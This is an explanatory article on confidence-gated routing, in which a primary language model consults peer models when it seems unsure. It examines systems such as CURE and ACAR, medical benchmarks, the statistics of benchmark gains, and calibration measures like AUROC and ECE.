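# Confidence-gated routing between language models: when asking other models improves reliability

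## What is confidence-gated routing between language models?

Confidence-gated routing sends every question to one language model and consults others only when the first seems unsure. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. If a test suggests that the first model's answer is probably right, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system sends the question to several other models, usually from other developers, and combines their answers into a single reply.

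People build confidence-gated routing systems because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A reader who cannot check an answer has little way to tell whether it is wrong, and in medicine or law a wrong answer can do harm. Asking other models might catch the mistake, but doing so for every question is slow and expensive, and the first answer is often fine. The system therefore asks them only when the first model's confidence is low. This improves reliability only if the confidence test picks out answers that are actually wrong and the other models do better on those questions than the first one did.

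### One question, start to finish

In an invented exam question, a man who takes lithium for bipolar disorder starts a new drug for high blood pressure, and a week later he is confused and has a coarse tremor. Which drug is the most likely cause: amlodipine, hydrochlorothiazide, doxazosin or metoprolol? The right answer is hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic that makes the kidneys hold on to lithium until it reaches toxic levels.

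The *primary model* receives the question first. Suppose the system asks it five times, and it answers amlodipine three times and hydrochlorothiazide twice. The majority answer, amlodipine, is wrong.

The *gate* is the rule that decides whether the user gets this answer. It compares a *confidence score*, a number meant to show how likely the answer is to be right, with a threshold. Here the score can be the share of runs that agree with the majority, 0.6, though there are many other ways to obtain one. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) writes the rule as s(x) < τ: question x goes to another model whenever its score s is below the threshold τ. This step is called *escalation*. With τ at 0.8, the lithium question is escalated. If the primary model had picked amlodipine all five times, the score would have been 1.0 and the user would have received the wrong answer.

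The question now goes to the *peer models*, which are about as strong as the primary model but usually come from other companies. In the simplest arrangement, each peer answers without seeing the others' answers. Suppose two of three peers choose hydrochlorothiazide and the third chooses doxazosin.

A *combining step* turns these replies into one answer. It can be a plain vote, which hydrochlorothiazide wins two to one. Alternatively, a *final model*, which may be the primary model again, can read the peers' answers and reasoning and write the reply. The explanation about the kidneys can then count for more than the number of votes, but so can a persuasive argument for the wrong drug.

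The last part is a *fallback* for questions that stay unsettled. If the three peers had named three different drugs, the system could decline to answer and refer the case to a pharmacist. Some systems have no fallback and must always answer. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) made the fallback central to a design that they tried on medical questions. A small model answers first, a larger model takes over when the small one's confidence is low, and a human expert handles the questions that the models cannot settle. The system uses the estimated chance that the answer is right to decide whether to use the larger model. It also measures how uncertain that estimate is. When the estimate is too uncertain, the question goes to the expert, sometimes without passing through the larger model.

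### Routers, cascades and ensembles

Several other designs also spread questions over a number of models, and researchers use the word "routing" loosely enough to cover most of them.

A *router*, in the strict sense, picks one model before any model answers. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a single decision that maps the question to one model in a pool. Given the lithium question, a router would classify it as pharmacology and choose a model with a good record in that subject. It could not detect that this model, once asked, is uncertain between two drugs.

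Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes Fugu, a commercial router that is itself a language model. A small added component scores every model in a pool for each incoming request, and the selected model handles the request. For the first stage of training, Sakana AI ran each model in the pool several times on questions with known answers and trained Fugu to predict which would do best. Fugu chooses a model without writing any text, so there is no first answer for a gate to test at that point.

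A *cascade* judges an answer before moving on and can use the same gate as the lithium example, but it differs in where it sends the question next. In the usual arrangement, described in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), a cheap model answers first, and the question goes to a stronger, more expensive model if the cheap one fails. The stronger model's answer replaces the first, so the answers don't need to be combined.

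A cascade can improve accuracy simply because the next model is better. A peer is no stronger than the primary model overall, so consulting it helps only where it makes different mistakes. Findings about gates should therefore carry over fairly well from cascades to peer consultation, but findings about how much escalation improves accuracy may not carry over at all.

An *ensemble* consults every model every time, so it has no gate. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) gives the example of LLM-Blender, a 2023 system that compares candidate answers in pairs and merges the best ones into a new text. Council, a mode of Microsoft's Researcher agent, runs an OpenAI and an Anthropic model at once and has a third model compare their reports, as a Microsoft employee posting as gauravanand explained in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026). The post describes no confidence gate,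 and both models run whenever the user selects Council. An ensemble compares a model's answer with the others' even when that model is confidently wrong, which a gated system may not do. However, it also adds the cost of running every model on easy questions, and the other models can overturn an answer that was right.

The designs also tend to serve different ends. Bouchard observes that cascades are in wide use as a means of cutting the cost of running models, and Moslem and Kelleher frame both routers and cascades as ways of trading performance against cost. The aim of consulting peers is fewer errors. Fanconi and van der Schaar's objective makes it easy to see how the two projects are related. Their system tries to minimise

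risk = P(error without abstention) + λ_c · E[cost] + λ_a · P(abstention)

where abstention means handing the question to a person, E[cost] is the average computing cost per question, and the two λ's are weights that the designer chooses. A large λ_c describes a business that wants acceptable answers cheaply. Someone who consults three peers about a drug interaction has set λ_c close to zero, and cares mainly about the first term. The weight on abstention still matters, because a system that refers everything to a pharmacist makes no errors and is of no use.

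### Where the idea came from

The gate combines two lines of work that were brought together in 2023. The older is self-consistency. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) had one model attempt each problem up to 40 times, with some randomness, and took the most frequent answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper also reported that answers with more agreement among attempts were more often right, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. The other line began with *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which built a cascade from commercial language models rather than an ensemble, because an ensemble queries every model for each question. A small model trained to score answers rated each one between 0 and 1.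 In one test, the system had to tell from a news headline which way the price of gold was moving. It accepted the answer of the cheap model GPT-J if it scored above 0.96, otherwise that of a second model, J1-L, if it scored above 0.37, and otherwise called GPT-4. It cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was about 1.5 points more accurate. Later that year, *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (Yue, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) combined the two ideas. Its experiments found that a trained scorer did poorly on intricate reasoning, where a faulty solution can look promising, so it used the agreement among 20 answers from GPT-3.5-turbo as the score. If the score was below the threshold, the system called GPT-4.

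Across six sets of reasoning problems, the best versions of Yue and colleagues' cascade reached an accuracy of about 0.929, against 0.931 for GPT-4 alone, at 40% of the cost. This is an excellent saving, but it doesn't reduce errors, since anyone willing to pay for GPT-4 could get the same accuracy without a gate. The same distinction matters when reading much of the cascade literature. These early cascades also didn't combine answers across models, because each new model's answer replaced the last. Later systems, such as CURE, a medical question-answering system, kept the gate and sent uncertain questions to peer models.

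### Two ways to judge a confidence score

*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. If a model gives ten answers 80% confidence each, it is well calibrated at that level if eight are right and overconfident if only five are. In the overconfident case, a hospital that set its gate at 0.8 would expect one error in five among answers that barely pass, but would get one in two. Designers can correct miscalibration afterwards if they have some questions with known answers. Fanconi and van der Schaar used 100 such questions to fit a curve from raw scores to observed accuracy, partly to make different models' scores comparable.

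A gate also needs scores that rank correct answers above wrong ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, a model might give three correct answers, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones, with scores of 0.7 and 0.3. Of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct answer scores higher in all but one (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

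A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If the same model had reported a confidence of 0.6 for all five answers, it would have been perfectly calibrated, since three out of five were right. But its AUROC would have been 0.5, because ties count half, and a gate would have had to pass all five answers or escalate all five. Halving the five original scores would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.83, because the order stays the same. The order is the more basic requirement for a gate, because a designer with enough test questions can move the threshold to suit badly scaled scores, but no threshold will separate right answers from wrong ones if the right ones don't tend to score higher.

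Even a high AUROC does not guarantee that escalation helps. AUROC measures how well the score separates the primary model's right answers from its wrong ones, not whether another model can correct the wrong ones. Bouchard shows that a score may be low mainly because the question is hard for every model. The gate then correctly escalates a wrong answer, but the next model gets it wrong too.

### The medical benchmarks

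Three sets of medical questions recur in evaluations of these systems. MedQA contains multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Many of the questions describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step, like the lithium question. MedMCQA contains four-option questions from entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India. PubMedQA takes its questions from biomedical research papers. The model reads a paper's abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe.

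All three tests have a short, fixed list of possible answers, which suits confidence gates well. A program can count how many runs chose the same letter, but two paragraphs of medical advice may agree in substance while sharing almost no wording. For this reason, Wang and colleagues restricted self-consistency to questions with a fixed set of answers, leaving free text until someone could devise a good measure of agreement. Short lists also make chance agreement more likely. Two models guessing at random will agree a quarter of the time on a four-option question and a third of the time on PubMedQA, so some of the agreement in these tests is due to chance.

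## How does a complete system work, step by step?

CURE and ACAR, two published systems, combine the same parts differently. CURE closely follows the lithium example, with a primary model, two peers and a final model, and was tested on the three medical benchmarks. ACAR measures uncertainty by running one model three times. For comparison, a full ensemble was also run on every task, which shows how much accuracy gating lost.

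### CURE: the primary model rates its own knowledge

Many of the best medical language models score well because of extra training on medical data, which small hospitals can't afford. *CURE* (Elshaer and Rashed, 2025) tried to reach similar accuracy by combining three general-purpose models without further training. The primary model is Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. It has 30.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 3.3 billion at a time, which reduces the computation needed to run it. The peers are Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and a Gemma model from Google DeepMind, with 12 billion. Elshaer and Rashed chose these models because they were trained on different data, so one model's training might cover what another's had missed.

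They call the second peer "Gemma 2 12B", but Google DeepMind's report *Gemma 2* (2024) lists only versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a later family that does include a 12-billion-parameter version. They probably used that model, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess.

CURE first gives Qwen the question, any accompanying context and the answer options, but tells it to "only evaluate your confidence" and not to answer. Qwen should reply "Sure" if it understands the question and is highly certain which option is correct, or "Not Sure" if it is uncertain about the topic or doesn't know the answer. The prompt allows no other output.

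This gate differs from the one in the lithium example in two ways. First, the model rates its confidence before it answers, so Qwen might recognise lithium poisoning as a familiar subject, reply "Sure", and then choose amlodipine. Second, the gate has no threshold. A hospital that wanted more caution could not raise τ from 0.8 to 0.9, and would have to reword the prompt without knowing whether that would work. A numerical rating would make a threshold possible. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, for example, reports an experiment in which six models answered MedMCQA questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, though such ratings may not be reliable.

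When Qwen replies "Sure", it answers the question itself and the process ends. Elshaer and Rashed report that 70–80% of questions took this route, so only 20–30% reached the peers.

### What the final model may answer

Phi-4 and Gemma each choose an option for the unsure questions without seeing the other's choice. Qwen, which now acts as the final model, receives only their two choices and not their reasoning, so a good explanation of how diuretics affect the kidneys could not change the outcome.

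The second prompt tells Qwen to synthesise the answers of "two agents". It repeats the question, context and options and states which option each agent chose. Qwen must reason step by step for 200 to 300 words, select the best option and attach confidence scores that add up to 100. This is the only extended reasoning in the process. Elshaer and Rashed say Qwen can switch into a "thinking" mode, but according to Qwen's model card, the version they cite is a non-thinking one.

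The required output format allows only "A" or "B" as the answer, and only A and B get confidence scores, although questions in MedQA and MedMCQA have at least four options. A and B might stand for the two agents' choices. Qwen could then side with either peer but couldn't offer a third answer. If Phi-4 chose doxazosin and Gemma chose metoprolol, the system would get the lithium question wrong even if Qwen worked out in its 200 words that hydrochlorothiazide was to blame. If both peers chose doxazosin, A and B would be the same answer and Qwen would have nothing to decide.

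Alternatively, A and B may be the exam's own letters, and then CURE could never answer C or D to an escalated question. That would be a serious bug on the two exam benchmarks but would make sense for yes/no questions, so perhaps Elshaer and Rashed printed the PubMedQA version of a prompt that they adapted for each benchmark, though they don't explain. The difference affects how to explain CURE's scores, because a referee can be right only when at least one of the peers is right.

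CURE also lacks a fallback for low confidence. The paper describes no use for the final confidence scores and no case in which the system declines to answer. Even if Qwen split its confidence 51 to 49 between two options, the user would get the option with 51. Qwen has no first answer of its own to compare with the peers' choices, which may make it more likely to accept a wrong one.

### One set of results, two baselines

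Elshaer and Rashed tested CURE on 1,000 questions from each benchmark. Their accuracy figures for Qwen alone differ between the text and the table for their ablation study (an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes), and they don't explain why.

| Benchmark | CURE | Qwen alone (text) | Gain | Qwen alone (ablation table) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 74.1% | 72.0% | 2.1 points | 73.0% | 1.1 points |
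| MedMCQA | 78.0% | 76.5% | 1.5 points | 70.3% | 7.7 points |
| PubMedQA | 95.0% | 94.8% | 0.2 points | 93.0% | 2.0 points |

The average gain is 1.3 points over the first baseline and 3.6 over the second. The paper's conclusion cites the 3.6-point gain. The abstract of the journal version, also called *CURE* (2025), describes the system as substantially better than single models.

How much of this could be luck in the choice of questions? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool. If a system gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

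SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

CURE's MedQA score of 74.1% has a standard error of √(0.741 × 0.259/1000), or 1.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 71.4% to 76.8%. Published intervals for similar scores are about as wide. For example, *MedJev* (2026) gives a medical model's MedQA score as 72.5%, with an interval from 69.8% to 75.3%.

The baseline score also has a standard error. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 2 points on MedQA and MedMCQA and 1 point on PubMedQA. A gain would have to be nearly 4 points on the first two benchmarks, and about 2 on the third, to make chance an unlikely explanation. Of the six gains in the table, only the 7.7-point gain on MedMCQA is clearly large enough. The 2.0-point gain on PubMedQA falls just short. According to *evalci* (2026), a 2-point gap between two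 models is often within the noise even on a few thousand questions.

This test is too strict on CURE, because both systems answered the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that this makes the same gap stronger evidence, since neither system could have got easier questions by luck. Miller therefore recommends comparing systems question by question. Let n be the number of questions, b the number that CURE gets right and Qwen alone gets wrong, and c the number that CURE gets wrong and Qwen alone gets right. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n. On MedQA, against the baseline in the text, b − c is 21. If CURE corrected 40 answers and spoiled 19, the standard error is 0.8 points and the gain is probably real. If it corrected 90 and spoiled 69, the standard error is 1.3 points and the gain could be chance. Elshaer and Rashed don't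 report b and c, so we can't tell which is the case. On PubMedQA, the gain over the baseline in the text is two questions in a thousand, which is too small to be evidence of an improvement.

There are good reasons to distrust the remaining gain, 7.7 points on MedMCQA. The two baselines for the same model are 6.2 points apart, and two random samples of 1,000 questions would differ by at least that much in fewer than 1 in 500 tries. Something else probably changed between the measurements, such as the prompt, the settings or the way of choosing questions. If the full system ran under the conditions of the higher baseline, its gain is 1.5 points. A 7.7-point gain also requires 77 more correct answers, which could come only from the 200 to 300 escalated questions, assuming that Qwen answers the others the same way with or without CURE. Accuracy on the escalated questions would have had to rise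 by 26 to 39 points.

### How did the peers do on the escalated questions?

The answer may be in a third set of figures in the paper. Elshaer and Rashed write that on MedQA, Phi-4 "contributed" an accuracy of 0.264, Gemma 0.232 and the final step 0.285, but they don't define these numbers. They are most likely accuracies on the escalated questions alone. They can't be additions to the baseline, because 72.0% plus 26.4% is far more than 74.1%.

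| Benchmark | Phi-4 | Gemma | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 26.4% | 23.2% | 28.5% |
| MedMCQA | 28.9% | 27.7% | 26.0% |
| PubMedQA | 61.5% | 48.1% | 47.0% |

If this reading is right, the peers were hardly better than chance on the two exam benchmarks, where guessing among four options gives 25%. On MedMCQA and PubMedQA, the final answer would have been less accurate than either peer's, and adopting Phi-4's choice would have worked better. The 7.7-point gain would also be practically impossible. CURE would have answered only 26% of the 200 to 300 escalated questions correctly, or at most 78, so Qwen alone would have had to get almost every one wrong.

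The gate looks much better on this reading. To reach 74.1% overall on MedQA, Qwen must have been right on roughly 86% to 94% of the questions it rated with high confidence, so its self-rating separated easy questions from hard ones. But the hard ones were hard for the other models too, which is the situation Bouchard warns about.

### Which PubMedQA?

CURE's best score, 95.0% on PubMedQA, raises a different problem. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) released 1,000 questions labelled by two annotators with medical training. The answers were 55.2% yes, 33.8% no and 11.0% maybe, and a single human reader scored 78.0%. The paper also released 211,300 questions that a program made from paper titles. Their answers are all yes or no, and 92.8% are yes.

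Elshaer and Rashed describe their test data as yes/no questions but don't say which PubMedQA set they used. If their 1,000 questions came from the automatically generated set, a program that always answered yes would score about 92.8%, and CURE would beat it by only about 2 points. Their comparison with other systems lists Vicuna-13B, an older general-purpose model, at 24.1% on MedQA, no better than guessing, and at 93.2% on PubMedQA. The PubMedQA figure comes from another study, so it doesn't show which questions CURE answered, but it does suggest that a model with little medical knowledge can score above 90% on some version of the benchmark.

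The doubt also applies to CURE's overall ranking, which depends on PubMedQA. CURE's average over the three benchmarks, 82.4%, is the highest in the comparison, 0.1 percentage points above that of Med-Gemini, a Google model for medicine. Without PubMedQA, Med-Gemini has the higher average, 79% to CURE's 76%.

### Three missing comparisons

Even a solid gain would not show which part of CURE caused it, because CURE combines several changes. It adds the choices of two peer models and has Qwen reason at length, and it does both only for questions on which Qwen has low confidence.

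Escalating every question would show how the gate affects accuracy. If CURE scored higher that way, Qwen must be answering "Sure" on some questions that it gets wrong and the peers would have corrected. If it scored lower, the gate is preventing the peers from replacing correct answers with wrong ones. Escalating as many questions as the gate does, but choosing them at random, would test whether Qwen's self-rating selects questions better than chance.

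The third comparison, in which Qwen reasons for 200 words about the same unsure questions without being told what other models chose, matters most for the case for consulting peers. Elshaer and Rashed's ablation study comes close to this. Qwen reasoned alone, step by step, about every question and scored 68.0% on MedQA, 66.1% on MedMCQA and 79.0% on PubMedQA. All three scores are lower than those of its direct answers. The PubMedQA score is 14 points lower, although the paper calls it a slight improvement. They conclude that reasoning helps only in combination with other models' input. But Qwen was sure of most of the questions in this test, and it had many correct answers among those that reasoning could change to wrong ones. Because it had few correct answers to lose on the unsure questions, reasoning could help there even if it lowered the average over the whole benchmark.

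Evidence from other studies doesn't fill the gap. *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination* followed 376 exam questions with "Are you sure?". ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok and Qwen changed between 4% and 8% of their answers, and accuracy changed by at most about half a percentage point. So simply challenging an answer achieves little, but this is a much weaker intervention than asking for a page of reasoning, and it was used on easy and hard questions alike. A more serious alternative is AdaThink-Med, the method in *Optimizing Inference-Time Compute for Medical Reasoning via Uncertainty Quantification*, which trains a single medical model to answer briefly when it is confident and to reason for longer when it isn't. This requires the extra training that CURE set out to avoid, but it shows that a confidence gate can trigger longer reasoning without a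 second model.

### ACAR: three samples decide how many models to call

Kumaresan (2026), in *ACAR*, ran one of the comparisons that CURE lacks. The primary model in ACAR is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, which attempts every task three times. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and computes a disagreement value:

σ = (number of different answers − 1)/2

Three identical answers give σ = 0, two different answers give 0.5 and three different answers give 1. The value then decides what happens next:

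- At σ = 0, ACAR returns the shared answer and calls no other model.
- At σ = 0.5, it calls two models "for verification".
- At σ = 1, it calls Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a judging step selects one of their responses.

Kumaresan chose three fixed levels over a continuous score to avoid tuning a threshold, which could overfit to a particular benchmark.

At the middle level, the printed algorithm has ACAR pick the majority answer from Gemini's three samples before it calls the two other models, and their replies can't change it. If Gemini answers the lithium question with amlodipine twice and hydrochlorothiazide once, ACAR returns amlodipine, even if both of the other models choose hydrochlorothiazide. Unless the actual program differs from the printed one, the extra calls cost money without correcting any errors.

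Other models can therefore affect the answer only when all three samples differ, and how often that happens depends heavily on the type of question. A model guessing at random among four options gives three different answers only three times in eight. On a yes/no question, three samples can't all differ, so ACAR would always return Gemini's own majority answer. By contrast, ACAR sent 96% of its coding tasks to all three models, because it counts two programs as different answers if they are written differently, even when they do the same job.

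Kumaresan states that all models ran at temperature 0, which removes the deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. At that setting, three attempts by the same model should nearly always agree, but all three differed from one another on 45.8% of tasks. Presumably the three attempts used a different temperature.

### What the gate cost in accuracy

Kumaresan tested ACAR on 1,510 tasks: 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 250 logic puzzles from Reasoning Gym, 200 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and 60 competition problems from MathArena. None were specifically medical. ACAR's accuracy ranged from 26.7% on MathArena to 60.5% on SuperGPQA. The fixed alternatives used Claude Sonnet 4 alone, Claude with GPT-4o, or all three models on every task.

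| System | Correct | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 686 | 45.4% | $17.04 |
| Two models, every task | 822 | 54.4% | $20.64 |
| ACAR | 839 | 55.6% | $20.34 |
| Three models, every task | 961 | 63.6% | $20.64 |

ACAR returned an answer without calling other models on 32.9% of tasks, called two on 21.3% and called all three on 45.8%. Kumaresan emphasises that it beat the two-model ensemble, but the lead is 17 tasks, or 1.2 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.8 points if the scores are independent. ACAR scored 8 points below the three-model ensemble, a gap of more than four standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. Although it avoided the full ensemble on 54.2% of tasks, it saved only 30 cents, or 1.5% of the bill.

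Kumaresan didn't test random escalation either, but we can estimate its accuracy from the table. If random selection had sent 45.8% of tasks to the three-model ensemble and the rest to Claude Sonnet 4, the expected accuracy would be 0.458 × 63.6 + 0.542 × 45.4, or 53.7%. ACAR did 1.9 points better, which is about one standard error. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the gate, because ACAR's unescalated answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the estimate uses Claude, the best single model. Kumaresan doesn't report Gemini's accuracy alone, so readers can't calculate from the paper how much ACAR improved on its primary model.

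Kumaresan searched a store of 837 past tasks for similar ones and added them to the prompts as examples, but accuracy fell from 55.6% to 52.4%. Most of the retrieved examples had little to do with the new task.

### When all three samples agree on a wrong answer

Kumaresan attributes the 8-point deficit to tasks on which Gemini gave the same wrong answer three times. ACAR treats such agreement as a sign that the task is easy, so it doesn't send the task to any other model. Kumaresan calls these errors unrecoverable and argues that no amount of ensembling would help.

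Its own results contradict the second half of that. The three samples come from a single model, so their agreement doesn't show how Claude or GPT-4o would have answered. Running all three models on every task produced 122 more correct answers than ACAR did. On the tasks where Gemini's samples all differed, both systems used the same three models and should have done about equally well. Nearly all of the 122 must then come from the roughly 820 tasks that ACAR didn't send to all three models. Using all three would have raised accuracy on those tasks by about 15 percentage points, so the errors were unrecoverable only because of ACAR's routing decision.

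Some of the 122 losses probably came from split samples rather than unanimous errors. On about 320 of the 820 tasks, Gemini's samples split two to one, and ACAR returned the majority answer regardless of what the other models replied. A small change to the algorithm, letting the two consulted models vote, might recover those losses. The rest would need a different gate. The paper doesn't give the number of unanimous wrong answers, but anyone could count them in the log of every decision that Kumaresan released.

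## How does a system tell that an answer is uncertain?

CURE uses its primary model's stated confidence, and ACAR counts the distinct answers among three samples. A gate can also use the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, the variation in meaning across several free-text replies, a separate program that predicts mistakes, or the answers of other models. These signals differ in how much computation and access to the model they need, and in which mistakes they miss.

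### Stated confidence

The simplest signal is a confidence rating that the model writes itself. The prompt asks for an answer and a rating from 0 to 100, which a program divides by 100 to get the confidence score. This adds a few words to the reply, or one short extra call if the system asks for the rating afterwards, and it works with any model.

But the model generates the rating like any other text, so it may not match how often the model is right. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The ratings were typically above 80 and in multiples of five, whether the answer was right or wrong. Their AUROC ranged from about 0.5, which is chance, for Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini to about 0.7 for GPT-4o.

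*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with a different prompt. The study took 655 licensing questions from five specialties, added two rephrasings of each to make 1,965, and had 12 models divide 100 points of confidence among the four options. The models' average confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when wrong. No model's gap was wider than 6 points. GPT-4o, one of the two most accurate models, averaged 64.4% when right and 59.0% when wrong. If its ratings follow a bell curve with the reported spread, that gap corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.60. One small model, Qwen2-7B, was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

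Those models date from 2024 or earlier. For *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin tested newer ones on 2,000 MedMCQA questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The model first explained and chose an answer. A second prompt then showed it the question and its answer and asked for a rating. The researchers summarised the results as expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by stated confidence:

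ECE = Σ (n_m/n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to 60 answers and gets 90% of them right, and assigns 70% confidence to another 40 and gets 60% of those right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.07.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
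| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

These errors are much smaller than those of some older models. In Omar and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 had an average confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 49%. But part of the improvement may come from higher accuracy alone. A model that usually reports about 90% confidence becomes well calibrated once it gets 90% of the questions right. If GPT-5 had rated every answer at 91, its ECE would have been about 0.04 at most, better than its actual 0.063, but its AUROC would have been 0.5. The Charité researchers don't report AUROC, so a designer can't tell from their results how well these ratings would work in a gate.

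The differences at the top of the table are also hard to interpret. The researchers computed ECE separately for each specialty, on 100 questions, and averaged the results. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance if all its ratings fell into one bin, and about 0.05 if they were spread evenly over four. Much of the 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could be due to chance.

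The scale of a model's confidence ratings depends on the prompt. When GPT-4o had to divide points among options, its average confidence was 63%, well below its accuracy of 74%. When Bentegeac and colleagues simply asked it for a rating, it gave more than 80. The questions also differed, but a designer who rewrites the prompt should expect to reset the threshold. Some answers also come without a usable rating. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini for confidence ratings on 50 hard science questions and could extract usable ones for only 39.

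### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence score. For the lithium question, a model might assign 0.55 to A (amlodipine), 0.40 to B (hydrochlorothiazide) and the rest to the other two options. It would then answer A with a score of 0.55. Some gates instead use the margin between the top two options, which is 0.15 here.

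Longer answers contain many tokens, so the system has to average. A common choice is perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p_t)

T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability of token t, given everything before it. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a perplexity of 1.67. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and higher values mean more doubt.

The model computes these probabilities anyway, so using them takes almost no extra computation, but the provider has to reveal them. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini models because their interfaces didn't offer token probabilities at the time. For all nine models they tested, the letter's probability separated right from wrong answers better than the stated rating did, with an AUROC ranging from 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.87 for GPT-4o.

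For GPT-4o, which got 89% of the questions right, the paper's best threshold let through 79% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones. A gate using it would have returned about 72% of answers directly, and 98% of those were right. It would have escalated the other 28%, of which about two thirds were also right. So when the primary model is accurate, most escalated answers are correct even with a good signal, and consulting the peers could change any of these to a wrong answer.

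Nearly all of GPT-4o's token probabilities lie close to 1, so the best threshold rounds to 100% and the useful information is in the small differences between them. Token probability is also awkward to use with models that reason before answering. Once the model has written "so the cause is hydrochlorothiazide", the answer letter B is nearly certain to follow, even if the reasoning was shaky. In free text, a low probability may only mean that there were several good ways to phrase the same answer.

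A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the token for "true". This needs a short second call. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared P(True) with perplexity, margin and stated confidence in a gate that decides whether a single model should answer directly or reason at length. On seven sets of questions, margin and perplexity worked best for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while P(True) and stated confidence often did worse than choosing questions at random. For Qwen3-32B, P(True) was the best of the four. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, none of them beat random choice consistently. A designer therefore has to test a signal on the model in question instead of relying on someone else's results.

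### Agreement among repeated samples

If the interface does not show probabilities, the system can estimate them by asking the same question k times, as in the first lithium example, and using the majority answer's share of the k samples as the score. If a model answers the lithium question B, B, B, C, B, the agreement is 0.8. This method works with any model and, unlike the letter's probability, takes account of reasoning, because attempts that lead to different drugs lower the agreement.

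Checking whether a model's samples agree fails when the model repeats the same mistake. Ding analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected, 50 per question in each run. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 was wrong in 52% of all cases, so answers with high agreement were only slightly more likely to be correct than its answers overall. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better on the same questions. Its samples reached 80% agreement less often, and when they did, the majority answer was wrong 36% of the time.

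GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and GPQA questions are much harder than typical exam questions, but the problem also occurs in medicine. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that o1, DeepSeek-R1 and other leading models of their time appeared overconfident, as measured by repeated sampling, on clinical problems that they often got wrong. Smaller models were even more overconfident.

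Some of the agreement between samples is unrelated to the content of the answers. When Ding reordered the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions. A model that favours certain letters will give consistent answers as long as the order stays fixed. Shuffling the options between samples would reveal this bias as disagreement.

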